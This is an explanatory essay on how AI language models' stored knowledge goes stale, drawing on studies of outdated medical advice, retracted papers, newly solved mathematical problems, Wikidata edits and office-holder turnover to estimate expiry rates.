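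Language models wrote the TempoMed-Bench questions, which may also have smoothed out any drop in accuracy after the training cutoff. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) found that questions written by a language model can lack the drop that appears with fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the same material.

A model's answers can also agree with guidance it has never seen. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* tested GPT-4 a few days after the World Health Organization published its 2024 guideline on chronic hepatitis B. The researchers wrote five patient cases for which the 2015 and 2024 guidelines gave different advice, and seven physicians assessed the answers. Agreement with the new guideline was 51% when GPT-4 relied on stored knowledge and 91% when it was given the new text. Five cases are very few, but partial agreement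 makes sense because panels base new advice on trials that are often already published, and a model may have seen those trials in training. This would reduce any drop in accuracy on guidance issued after the training cutoff.

### Advice detached from its date

Guan and colleagues then changed the year in each question to that of the older guideline, which made the older advice correct. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its earlier level. GPT-5 got 37.7% of these questions right. When the questions named the newer year, GPT-5 had chosen the same older advice in about 17% of the answers that picked a recommendation, so changing the year changed only about one answer in five.

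The models tend to give one version of the advice regardless of the date, usually the newer version. This is a problem for anyone using a model to check whether a treatment in an old medical record was standard at the time.

In a further test, the researchers asked models whether a recommendation was in force in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old advice to the new in the right year in 3.6% of cases, and in 78.2% its answers followed no coherent pattern. However, the standard was strict because it required a model to endorse the older advice even for years before the organisation had published it.

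### Declining and searching

Use of "I don't know" varied widely, even between models from one developer. GPT-4o chose it for 36.7% of questions and GPT-4.1 never did. GPT-4o gave 55% fewer outdated answers than GPT-4.1 (a difference of about 9 percentage points) and 37% fewer current ones (26 points), so it gave nearly three fewer current answers for every outdated one it avoided. When the models picked a recommendation, 14% of GPT-4o's choices were outdated, compared with 19% of GPT-4.1's. GPT-5 gave six outdated answers for every "I don't know".

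Search tools helped little with current guidance. Guan and colleagues connected GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to ToolUniverse and Biomni, two systems that can search biomedical literature. On questions about the newer guideline, the effect ranged from a loss of 3.15 percentage points (GPT-5 with Biomni) to a gain of 5.6 (GPT-5 with ToolUniverse). The largest gain they report, 14.14 points, was on questions about the older guideline, where GPT-5 had done poorly without the tools.

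They attribute the poor results mainly to conflicts among the retrieved documents. In their example, about follow-up after treatment for a stomach or bowel tumour, a search by GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 found the right guideline along with several other documents, and the answer was still wrong. But the abstract the search returned for that guideline doesn't mention follow-up, so the model may never have had the relevant recommendation.

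### One guideline before and after an update

*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* tries to isolate the effect of the cutoff by giving GPT and Llama models the same questions, with identical prompts, about changes to a single guideline. The study generated 363 multiple-choice questions from the differences between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 treatment guideline.

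GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, whose cutoffs came before the 2023 version of the guidance, did significantly worse than the models with later cutoffs. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B all scored above 90%. Accuracy rose sharply only when a model's presumed training period included the newer version, which the study concludes matters more than model size.

The same pattern appears in two model families, which supports that conclusion, but the models with later cutoffs are also more capable in general. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, has more than five times as many weights as Llama-2-13B. A capable model with an early cutoff would be a better test. Questions about advice that stayed the same would be too, because the older models should answer them about as well as the newer ones if the cutoff is the whole explanation.

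GPT-5 scored over 90% here, well above its 71% on TempoMed-Bench. The questions differ, but so does the amount written about each topic. COVID-19 treatment was one of the most discussed subjects in medicine, and few guidelines attract nearly as much writing within months of publication.

### Why older advice can outweigh newer advice

A language model trained on both the old and new editions of a guideline learns two competing answers to the same question, because training on the new edition doesn't erase what the model learned from the old one. Each passage in the training text adjusts the weights to make similar text more likely, so, other things being equal, the model is more likely to give the answer that appears more often.

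The older edition of a guideline has had longer to accumulate mentions online. Suppose each edition attracts the same number of web pages per year while it is in force, and a panel replaces the first after 7.2 years, the median gap in the NICE comparison. If the second edition is one year old at the training cutoff, pages about the first outnumber pages about the second by about seven to one. The second catches up only after 7.2 years in force. That would take less time if the web grew, and longer if new pages kept citing the old edition. This slow build-up would produce a gradual decline in accuracy for recent guidelines, like the one in TempoMed-Bench. It would also make a model's effective cutoff for a medical topic earlier than its stated cutoff.

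Vladika and colleagues looked for this pattern in Dolma, the public text collection they identify as OLMo 2's training data, by counting how often each Cochrane review's title appeared. The counts fell almost steadily from the earliest reviews to the latest. They also found that average scores on MedRevQA were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. The models' training cutoffs were in 2023, which could explain a drop for the last year or two but not for 2017.

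Two problems weaken the link between those counts and stale answers. Cochrane often keeps a review's title when it updates the review, so counting titles cannot always separate the old edition from the new. OLMo 2 is the only model whose training text the researchers could search, and its recall was about the same for old verdicts (35.3%) as for new ones (35.7%).

Results from outside medicine fit the explanation better. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found that models did best on historical and timeless questions in a French trivia set and worse on questions about recent decades. It also suggests repetition in training text as a cause. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested OLMo 2 models, before their training as assistants, on facts that change periodically, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. The models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff for 4% of prompts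 and an older, once-correct answer for 81%.

In some of these cases, the model has learned the newer fact but still answers with the older one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) looked at facts for which four open models could produce the newer answer when the prompt included a date cue. The models still preferred the older answer in 4% to 10% of those cases. Better training data alone may not remove this kind of error, since the model already has the information.

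How often advice appears in the training text can't be the only influence, because GPT-5 chose the newer advice on TempoMed-Bench almost five times as often as the older advice. Naming the year in the question probably helped a little. Developers may also give recent text more weight in training. Vladika and colleagues suggest this as a reason for Llama 3.3's better score on new verdicts.

### Results from newer models

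The evidence on models released after GPT-5 (August 2025) is less direct. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) used an older test based on the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American group of cancer centres. The network revises its guideline for the most common type of lung cancer four to six times a year, and only 43.8% of the test's lung-cancer answers still agree with it. A model that always gave current advice would therefore score at most 43.8% on those questions.

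GPT-5.4 scored 82.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 50.6%. GPT-5.4 must then have matched superseded advice on at least 38% of all questions, or about two-thirds of those whose answer had changed. For the changed questions, the minimum is nearly three-quarters for Gemini and about an eighth for Claude. Claude also did slightly better than the other two on a separate test of current cancer staging, which suggests that its lower score partly reflects more current knowledge.

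These minimums may exaggerate how outdated the models are in ordinary use. The answer options come from the older guideline, and a model can't choose the current recommendation if the options leave it out. The models may also have seen the test's published answers during training.

Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, tested Gemini models on more recent changes. They compared the December 2025 and September 2026 versions of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors, and generated 630 patient cases from advice that had changed in 140 topics. The models wrote their own treatment plans instead of choosing from a list, and the cases didn't mention a guideline, which is closer to how people use these systems.

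Web search raised adherence to the updated advice by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points on the study's general set of cases. The larger gain suggests that the models' stored knowledge was less complete where advice had recently changed. With search, the models still did much worse than when they were given the updated guidance itself. But even when given the relevant passages, GPT-5.6 Sol fully applied only 77.9% of guideline revisions in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026).

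## Scientific findings, retracted papers and solved problems

Most of science has no body like NICE that announces when a finding no longer holds. Researchers have therefore measured things that are easier to observe, such as how long scientists keep citing a paper or how often journals retract one, though neither measure gives the rate at which findings stop holding.

### How long papers stay in use

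A journal's cited half-life is the median age of its articles cited in a given year. Davis and Cochran (2015), in *Cited Half-Life of the Journal Literature*, put the average at 6.5 years, using data on 13,455 journals from 1997 to 2013. The average was 5.6 years in oncology, 9.9 in mathematics and 10.7 in history.

These cited half-lives do not measure how quickly findings become false. If they did, half the theorems of ten years ago would now be false. In gastroenterology and hepatology, the cited half-life was 5.8 years, but the conclusions about liver disease that Poynard and colleagues tracked had a half-life of 45 years.

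Cited papers tend to be recent partly because the literature keeps growing. Suppose it grows at a rate *g* and researchers choose their references at random from everything published. The number of papers of age *a* is then proportional to exp(−*ga*), so the median age of a reference is ln 2 / *g*. With growth of 5% a year, that is about 14 years, even though no paper has become less useful. If researchers also cite each paper less as it ages, at a rate *d*, the median age becomes ln 2 / (*g* + *d*). A cited half-life of 6.5 years makes *g* + *d* about 10.7% a year. Growth would account for almost half of that, and the rest would include every other reason for not citing a paper, including that it is wrong.

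One such reason is that a finding can become so familiar that nobody cites it any more, which the information scientist Eugene Garfield called "obliteration by incorporation". Conventions also differ between fields. Taxonomists still use very old papers because the oldest name for a species generally takes priority, according to *Ozymandias*, a paper about a database of Australian wildlife.

*Does knowledge have a half-life?* (2023), by Chow, Tateishi and colleagues, began with a peer reviewer telling one of them to replace a good 2005 paper because it was "old". The researchers sampled up to five research articles a year, from 1996 to 2020, from each of eight leading medical and general science journals. They left out references in the methods sections, which often concern techniques and software. The remaining 17,895 references were 7.5 years old on average, and more than 70% dated from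 the previous ten years. The average age rose slightly over the period, although the researchers had expected scientists to cite old work less and less.

Some researchers use "knowledge half-life" to describe how scientists discount older work, without claiming that the older work is false. They worry that scientists may be neglecting findings that still hold. For example, some of the strongest evidence that restricting access to the means of suicide saves lives is decades old.

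The difference between no longer being cited and no longer being true is largest for very old papers. Ioannidis, Belbasis and Evangelou (2010) found in *Fifty-Year Fate and Impact of General Medical Journals* that only 13 of 5,223 papers from 1959 received at least five citations in 2009. Yet Poynard and colleagues estimated that 47% of non-surgical conclusions about liver disease were still valid after 50 years, so a model that repeats a paper nobody cites any more may well be right.

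### The half-life of facts

Samuel Arbesman's *The Half-Life of Facts* (2012) popularized the idea of measuring how fast facts go out of date. The book compares facts to radioactive atoms. We can predict what share of a large group of atoms will decay in a year, but not when a particular atom will. Similarly, someone who relies on a model whose training has ended can estimate how many of its statements are out of date without knowing which ones.

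Figures for the half-life of knowledge often mix different things. *Are you gonna publish that?*, a study of psychology dissertations, cites estimates that half the knowledge in psychology becomes "disproven or obsolete" in seven to nine years. That was good enough for the study, which used the number only to decide how long to search for published versions of the dissertations. But like the 45-year figure for liver disease, it would overstate how often a model is wrong.

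The comparison with atoms is also limited because scientific statements depend on shared methods and instruments. A new method can overturn or settle many of them at once, whereas atoms decay independently of one another, at a rate that ordinary outside conditions barely change.

### Retracted papers

A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) counts 1,657 retracted articles and 3,035,375 published ones for 2024 in Scopus, a large index of research, or about one retraction per 1,800 articles. The specialists in the liver study judged 21% of the conclusions they assessed to be false, so retractions probably account for a tiny part of the scientific findings that are wrong.

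Retractions can also come very late. In 1998, *The Lancet* published Andrew Wakefield's paper suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. It retracted the paper in 2010, years after other scientists had rejected the claim. The date of a retraction is therefore a poor guide to when a finding stopped being credible.

A retraction doesn't always mean that the result is false. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) tallied the reasons given in the retraction notices for about 12,650 papers. Errors or unreliable results appeared in 27% of cases, fake-paper businesses or manipulated peer review in 22%, plagiarism in 11% and duplicate publication in 10%. A plagiarised result may be correct, since the original paper could be sound.

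Gracia mainly asked whether such papers end up in the text that models learn from. The study searched peS2o, the scientific part of the Dolma collection, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, and found about 12,200. For 79% of a sample of 145, the collection contained no mention of the retraction. An AI model did the reading, but 145 of 150 matches checked were correct, so the count is probably close.

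Training a model on this collection alone would therefore expose it to thousands of withdrawn findings with no sign that anything was wrong. Real training text also includes news and web pages, which report some retractions. Later papers can make matters worse, because scientists go on citing withdrawn work. Of 397 retracted papers that Gracia drew at random, 53% were cited at least once in work published a year or more after the retraction. Most had very few of these late citations, however, and one paper received 637 of the 2,210.

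### What models know about retractions

A 2025 study of ChatGPT by Mike Thelwall and colleagues suggested that models might never take an article's retraction into account when discussing the article. The models might not have learned of the retractions, or they might have learned of them but not used the information. In the second case, a better question could get them to use it.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, therefore gave three models each article's title and abstract and asked directly whether a journal had retracted it. The articles came from the ChatGPT study, which had started with the 250 retracted or questioned articles that attracted the most attention on social media. Of these, 161 had an abstract and a retraction date before October 2023. All three models had cutoffs at least nine months after that, and none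 could search the web.

OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 29 of the 161 retractions (18%), Google's Gemma 3 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 19 (12%). These were well-known cases, so the models would probably do worse on ordinary ones. All three models identified the same 14 retractions, and none identified any of another 125. If their answers had been independent, the expected number identified by all three would have been less than one. The models evidently learned about the same few cases, perhaps those written about most.

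The question's instruction to answer "from its title and abstract" may have lowered the scores. The models often replied that the text gave no sign of a retraction, so they may know of more retractions than they reported. But most people who ask a model about a finding don't mention retraction, and they are unlikely to get a warning, since the models seldom gave one even when asked directly.

Thelwall ran the same check on 34,070 articles that journals had not retracted. From titles and abstracts, the models made 28 false claims of retraction in about 48,800 usable answers. This very low rate shows that the models were not simply guessing on the famous cases. But retractions are so rare that false claims would still outnumber correct ones in ordinary use. If a million articles had the same share of retractions as Scopus, about 550 would be retracted. At the average rates in the test, a model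 would flag about 80 of those and about 570 articles that had not been retracted, so only about one flag in eight would be correct.

The details the models gave were also unreliable. According to Gemma, a journal had withdrawn a paper on superconductors because of fabricated data. The retraction notice listed concerns about where the materials came from, how the researchers processed their measurements and whether the electrical data were reliable, but it did not mention fabrication.

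A clear label helps models choose corrected text over the original, at least in a related task. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of passages from EU law. Without labels, they chose the corrected version about half the time. When each version was dated and the correction was labelled, the four larger models chose it in at least 99% of cases. The test did not include retracted papers, but a retraction notice attached to a paper gives a model the same kind of information.

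### Failed replications

A failed replication, in which researchers repeat a study and do not get the original result, usually does not lead to a retraction. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported its attempt to repeat 100 published studies. Of the original studies, 97% had statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the repeats.

Most failed replications involve claims that were never true or that exaggerated a real effect. Replication studies therefore help to estimate how many errors a model starts with, but are of little use for estimating how many it gains with age. The exceptions are mainly in research on societies, where a survey result about people's attitudes may have been accurate in 1990 and fail to replicate now because the attitudes have changed.

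### When "this problem is open" stops being true

In mathematics, by contrast, "once a theorem is proven it stays proven" (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*), but statements about which problems are still open do expire.

The Riemann hypothesis is the best-known case. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture that tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. The statement that it was unproved stayed true for 167 years. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The next day, independent mathematicians used several checking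 programs to confirm that the steps were valid.

A model whose training text ended before the Riemann hypothesis was proved will describe it as unproved unless it looks up the news. It will also describe as conditional the many results that mathematicians had shown to hold if the hypothesis is true. One proof can therefore make many of a model's answers out of date.

The label "open" on a less famous problem can be out of date before a model is even trained. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the status of 111 of these problems changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. The number of status changes can therefore rise suddenly when people are only catching up with old work.

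A report that a problem has been solved can also go out of date. In October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred papers by one of its models, with results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs by the end of that week. The company described 63% of the problems as fully solved and reported solving special cases of another 27%. It is still correct to call a problem open when only a special case has been solved, but that answer omits important progress.

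### How fast open problems expired before and during 2026

AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimated the earlier rate at which mathematicians resolved conjectures. The researchers collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when each was proposed and, if applicable, resolved, and updated the list in 2020. The data closely fitted a constant rate of resolution, with a half-life of about 100 years. The list contains only conjectures still remembered as notable, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

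djbinder counted resolutions among the 100 open problems that mathematical papers mention most. Of these, 32 fell in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of results from AI systems. The earlier record for a whole year was four, and the total for 1992 to 2025 was less than 32. That is under one a year on average, which agrees reasonably well with the AI Impacts estimate.

If 32% of the statements expire in half a year, the expiry rate *h* is −ln(0.68) / 0.5, or 0.77 a year, and the half-life is about 11 months. The table shows what each rate would mean for a model that, at its training cutoff, correctly describes all 100 problems as open.

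| Rate | Half-life | Wrong after one year | Wrong after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, before the 2026 wave | 100 years | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Earlier record year (4 of 100) | 17 years | 4% | 8% |
| Six months to December 2026, if sustained | 11 months | 54% | 79% |

Chance can't explain the jump. The expected number of resolutions in six months is 0.35 at the AI Impacts rate and two at the rate of the record year. The rate changed because a new method worked on many problems in the same period. Even a curve that closely fit the earlier data would not have predicted the change.

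As problems were solved, written expectations of what AI could do also went out of date. An article in Scientific American said that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems". At the time, no major mathematics journal had published a peer-reviewed proof that cited the use of language models. A model that learned from articles like this one would now be wrong about which problems are unsolved and what AI can do.

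### Why the 2026 rate is a poor forecast

The figures in the last row of the table depend on the rate staying the same, and there is good reason to doubt that it will, because any new method first solves the problems that suit it. Suppose that 40 of the 100 problems were within reach of the AI systems of 2026, and that the other 60 are still solved at the old rate. After 32 solutions, eight problems within reach are left. If the systems solve those at the same proportional speed, about seven of the 100 problems will be solved in the next six months, rather than the 22 expected at a constant rate for the whole set.

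The number 40 is invented, and nobody knows the real one. More capable models would be able to solve more problems, which could keep the rate high or raise it. But then the rate would depend on how fast AI improves, which the count of solved problems does not measure.

Leech and colleagues report that the model behind OpenAI's October release had results for 372 of about 4,000 problems it attempted, or 9%, compared with 45% in an earlier announcement. The problems were different, so the gap shows that a rate from one set of problems may be far off for another, but it does not show that progress slowed. The 100 most-mentioned problems are a very unusual set because they are famous and therefore likely to attract more effort than most.

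The supply of suitable problems may also shrink. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a warning that people are now mining the good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion".

The age of a model's knowledge alone is a weak guide to how many of these statements are wrong. A model with a cutoff at the end of 2023 would have had at most a few of the 100 problems wrong two years later, while one with a cutoff in early June 2026 had about a third wrong after six months. A half-life describes the period in which it was measured, so an estimate for a model in use today needs recent data from the same field and a wide margin for sudden change.

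## Facts in encyclopedias and databases

Counting edits to Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata greatly overstates how fast facts expire, because most edits don't reflect a change in the world. Both sites keep a dated record of nearly every edit, and Wikidata received 20 million edits in February 2021 alone.

### What an edit records

Wikidata stores a fact as an item, a property and a value, such as "Cristiano Ronaldo", "member of sports team" and "Al-Nassr". In *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?*, Shrinivasan and Razniewski (2022) examined the 27 changes made to Ronaldo's entry in 2018. Only two reflected events from that year, one of them his move to Juventus. Ten were late additions, such as his father's name, and 15 were corrections, such as a change in his height from 185 cm to 185.4 cm.

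They then collected 4,429 changes made in 2020 to the entries for 2,533 Premier League footballers. For each of four properties, they drew 50 changes at random and judged by hand why each was made.

| Property | Change in the world | Late addition | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 17% | 47% | 35% |
| Award won | 15% | 58% | 26% |
| Competition entered | 2% | 67% | 31% |
| Country represented | 0% | 76% | 24% |
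| All four | 9% | 62% | 29% |

Treating all 200 edits as expired facts would overstate the number of real changes about elevenfold. Even the 9% overstates how many facts expired, because a new award makes a list of awards incomplete but leaves the older entries correct. Only the changes of team, about 4% of the sample, made an earlier statement false.

Millions of edits are too many to sort by hand, so Shrinivasan and Razniewski tested automatic rules on the same 200 edits. Corrections are easy to spot because they replace or remove an existing value. The best rule for separating real changes from late additions was to look for a start date within the period studied. It found 87% of the real changes, and 83% of the edits it picked out were real changes. Another rule assumed that any existing list was complete, so every new entry had to be a real change. That rule was right only 23% of the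 time.

Almost all the real changes were to teams and awards. The number of past edits did not help identify such changeable properties, and for footballers it identified none correctly. Counting the values listed for each property worked much better, since a player with five listed clubs has evidently changed clubs.

Shrinivasan and Razniewski also trained a simple statistical model to identify which entries had changed between 2017 and 2020. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real changes it found with the share of its predicted changes that were correct, was 83% for footballers' teams, 73% for politicians' posts and 64% for football clubs' head coaches. Half the test entries had changed, so labelling every entry "changed" would score 67%, which is higher than the model's score for coaches and only six points below its score for politicians' posts.

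The best scores also came from using the latest Wikipedia article about each person or club, which editors could have updated after the change. Words such as "contract" and "2018" counted as evidence of a change. The method therefore mostly detects changes that someone has already written about, in text that a frozen model does not have. Using age, which anyone can work out in advance, scored 75% for players' teams but only 53% for politicians' posts.

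Counting deletions instead of edits doesn't solve the problem. *Wikidated 1.0* (Schmelzeisen, Dima and Staab, 2021) processed Wikidata's public history from 2012 to June 2021, about 1.4 billion revisions, and found that 80% of them deleted nothing. Editors had deleted about a tenth of the statements ever added, half of those within 236 days of being added. The researchers could not tell whether the late deletions followed changes in the world or the slow discovery of errors. About 52,000 statements had been removed and restored more than 100 times each, probably by competing bots.

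Deletions can also miss facts that have expired. When a footballer changes clubs, Wikidata normally keeps the old club and adds an end date instead of deleting the statement.

### When the wording changes but the fact doesn't

Encyclopedia text changes much faster. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (Karhade, 2026) sampled 50 revisions from each of 107 Wikipedia articles and extracted 11,157 "facts". Later revisions superseded 68.2% of them, and the median lifetime was 99 days.

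These figures measure how long a passage of text lasts. Software converted each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared it with the same passage in the next sampled revision. If the two differed by more than a threshold, the old version counted as superseded. One of the articles is about the speed of light, which has had an exact defined value since 1983, but a thorough rewrite of its opening sentence would still count as the end of a fact.

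| Type of text | Number | Superseded | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence | 1,696 | 92% | 43 days |
| Section summary | 8,601 | 65% | 93 days |
| Field in the summary box | 325 | 37% | 3,650 days |
| Category label | 535 | 0% | 7,358 days |

More than 90% of the items are prose, which editors reword constantly. Entries in the summary boxes, such as a population or a chemical formula, come closest to single facts, and editors replaced far fewer of them. Their median lifetime is ten years, but this isn't a half-life. Category labels have a median lifetime of 20 years even though none was ever replaced, so the lifetimes must include items that were still in place when the record ended. For those items, the lifetime is only how long the study could observe them.

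Karhade's survival curves do support a point that also applies to facts. They have the form

*S(t)* = exp(−(*t*/*τ*)^*κ*),

where *τ* sets the time scale and *κ* the shape. If *κ* is 1, the expiry rate is constant, and if it is below 1, the rate falls with age. In the six groups of Wikipedia text that Karhade fitted, *κ* was between 0.17 and 0.35. For the group made up mainly of opening sentences, the fitted curve loses half the items in about 64 days but keeps 28% for a year. At a constant rate with the same half-life, only 2% would last that long.

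Karhade concludes that text becomes less likely to change the longer it survives. But a mixture of fast-changing and slow-changing passages would produce the same pattern. Either way, the oldest surviving text is the safest to rely on.

### From tenures to expiry rates

For a post that one person holds at a time, the length of past tenures is a more direct measure. If a post changes hands every *m* years on average, a statement naming its holder has a long-run expiry rate of 1/*m* per year. The table applies this to three posts whose holders AI assistants got wrong in 2025, using public lists of past holders and leaving out acting ones.

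| Office | Holders counted | Average tenure | Expiry rate, per year | Half-life | Out of date after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO secretary general | 13, 1952–2024 | 5.6 years | 18% | 3.9 years | 30% |
| German chancellor | 9, 1949–2025 | 8.4 years | 12% | 5.8 years | 21% |
| Pope | 10, 1903–2025 | 12.2 years | 8% | 8.4 years | 15% |

The last two columns assume a constant rate, but individual tenures vary widely. John Paul I was pope for 33 days, and John Paul II for more than 26 years.

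The rate at which an office changes hands can also shift. Nine British prime ministers left office between May 1979 and July 2024, after an average of five years each. Four of them took office and left between July 2016 and July 2024, an average of two years each. An expiry rate of 20% a year would have been a reasonable estimate in 2016 but far too low for the next eight years.

Facts about which club a footballer plays for change even faster. Shrinivasan and Razniewski describe players who move every year early in their careers and every three or four years later on. If the chance of a move were constant within each of these stages, about 63% of statements naming a young player's club would be out of date after a year, compared with about 25% for an older player.

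The same conversion works for chief executives and coaches, whose tenures vary widely between companies and clubs. If a group of companies replaces its chief executives every seven years on average, the expiry rate is 14% a year. If a league's clubs replace their head coaches every 18 months, the rate is 67% a year, and about half of the statements naming those coaches are out of date within a year.

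*StaleBench* (2026), a test of outdated entries in the memory of AI agents, uses 892 Wikidata facts about sports teams, employers, coaches, heads of government and similar subjects. Each fact had an average of 2.1 different values from 2010 to 2020, or 1.1 changes in ten years, which suggests that a mixture of such facts changes at a rate of roughly 11% a year.

That figure could be too high or too low. The test includes only facts that changed at least once, which raises the rate. But it also leaves out facts with more than one value in any year, and those probably include many posts whose holder changed mid-year. Only 900 of the 5,839 original facts passed this filter.

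Most other knowledge changes much more slowly. *Beyond Questions* (2026), a study of what models know, sorted 100 randomly chosen subjects by how likely knowledge about them was to change. It concluded that conflicts caused by change were possible but unlikely to dominate in the near future.

### Facts that expire together

An average rate describes a large set of positions that change hands at unrelated times, but many positions have fixed terms. The US presidency normally changes hands only on 20 January after an election. A model with a training cutoff in December 2024 gave an outdated answer to "Who is the president?" within weeks, while one with a cutoff in February 2025 will probably be right for almost four years. A constant rate would predict almost the same risk for both, because their cutoffs are only two months apart.

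Shared election dates make many facts go out of date at once. In November 2026, 36 American states elected governors, and most of the winners take office in January 2027. A model with a cutoff in autumn 2026 will have almost all governors right in December but may have many wrong a few weeks later.

Other facts change on a schedule that isn't set by a term of office. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested models on 18 recurring facts, including the host of the most recent football World Cup and the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster's latest word of the year. The correct answer to the World Cup question was "Qatar" from late 2022 until the 2026 tournament, while the word of the year changes every year.

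A single decision, like an election, can make many facts outdated at once. In 2025 Vietnam merged most of its provinces and large cities, reducing 63 units to 34. *ViAdminShift* (2026) uses this reform to test language models. It stores the old answer to each question to distinguish outdated answers from invented ones. It also includes units that the reform didn't change, as a control. If a model does equally badly on those, old training text isn't the explanation.

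### What models answer about posts and teams

In *DyKnow*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2024) asked 24 models to name the leaders of large economies, the teams of famous athletes and the heads of major organisations, 130 facts in all. They compared the answers with Wikidata as it stood on 18 December 2023. They counted an answer as outdated if it named a former value and irrelevant if it matched no value listed in Wikidata.

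GPT-4 was correct on 80% of the facts, outdated on 13% and irrelevant on 7%. For the version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5, the shares were 57%, 35% and 8%, and for GPT-2, from 2019, they were 26%, 42% and 32%. These scores are generous because each question was asked in three wordings and only one answer had to be correct.

All these models are now old, but the results allow a rough check on the tenure-based rates. GPT-4's training data ended in April 2023, about 0.64 years before the comparison date, and ChatGPT's in September 2021, about 2.2 years before. Leaving out irrelevant answers, 14% of GPT-4's answers and 38% of ChatGPT's were outdated. If both models were fully up to date at their cutoffs, the implied expiry rates are

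−ln(0.86) / 0.64 ≈ 0.24 and −ln(0.62) / 2.2 ≈ 0.22 per year.

The close agreement is partly luck, because with only 130 facts, chance could put the GPT-4 figure anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.35. The models had probably also missed some changes from before their cutoffs, which would make the true rate lower. Still, around 20% a year is plausible for a set that mixes heads of government with athletes.

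A model may give an outdated answer even if it has learned the newer one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* found this problem in four open models, using a test drawn from 8,746 changes of post-holder in Wikidata. The base version of Llama 3 gave outdated answers for 36% of the facts, compared with 14% for the version trained as an assistant, though the assistant version was also instructed to answer with the name only. The base model had probably learned many of the newer names without producing them. The tendency to prefer the old name was strongest for heads of state and chief executives.

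In *EvolveBench*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models who held a post, or which team an athlete played for, at a stated time in the past. The best model, GPT-4o, was right 72% of the time when the question named a single day and 76% when it gave the whole period. On whole-period questions, the models averaged 80% for heads of state, 56% for companies, 43% for athletes and 26% for other organisations.

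These scores measure how much a model knows, not how stale its knowledge is, because the right answer to a question about 2007 never expires. When GPT-4o was wrong about a particular day, about half its answers named someone from another period and the rest matched nobody on the list. A model may therefore be wrong about little-known organisations mainly because it never learned the answer. Outdated knowledge will account for a larger share of the errors in tests such as *DyKnow*, which cover only famous subjects.

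The database used as an answer key can be wrong too. Zhu and colleagues found that Wikidata's dates for athletes were often inaccurate, especially when a player was on loan, so they replaced them with dates from a sports statistics site.

Tests of newer models need to account for how the question is asked. *ViAdminShift* cites earlier work in which models often picked the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one in their own words. Most people don't give a chatbot a list of possible answers when they ask it who runs a company. Some researchers look for signs of a changed fact inside the model instead of relying on the wording of its answers, as in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026).

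### "Who is the Pope?"

The EBU study, which the BBC led, tested the products that people use. Broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. With each question, the broadcaster asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers against the facts on the day of the answer, so later events did not count against an assistant.

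The EBU found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common was poor sourcing (31% of answers), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). The inaccuracy rate was similar for all four assistants, from 18% to 22%. The EBU calls outdated information one of the most common accuracy problems but doesn't count it separately.

Each of the four assistants answered the question about the pope up to 23 times, for a maximum of 92 answers. The report prints three that named Francis but doesn't include a count of other wrong answers.

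ChatGPT's answer linked to the Wikipedia article about Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, which has nothing to do with the papacy, and Gemini gave no source. In both cases the name could easily have come from the model's weights. Copilot cited the Dutch Wikipedia article about Francis and gave the date of his death, so it had current information and still gave the wrong answer.

The causes of two other errors seem clearer, and they differ. In an answer for Radio France, Gemini treated Donald Trump's re-election as something that might happen, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. The most likely cause is old training text. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. That error came from an outdated document in the search results, so a model with a newer cutoff could have made it too.

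The errors also vary in how out of date they are. Deutsche Welle's part of the EBU study found AI assistants naming Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him, and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO eight months after Mark Rutte had taken over.

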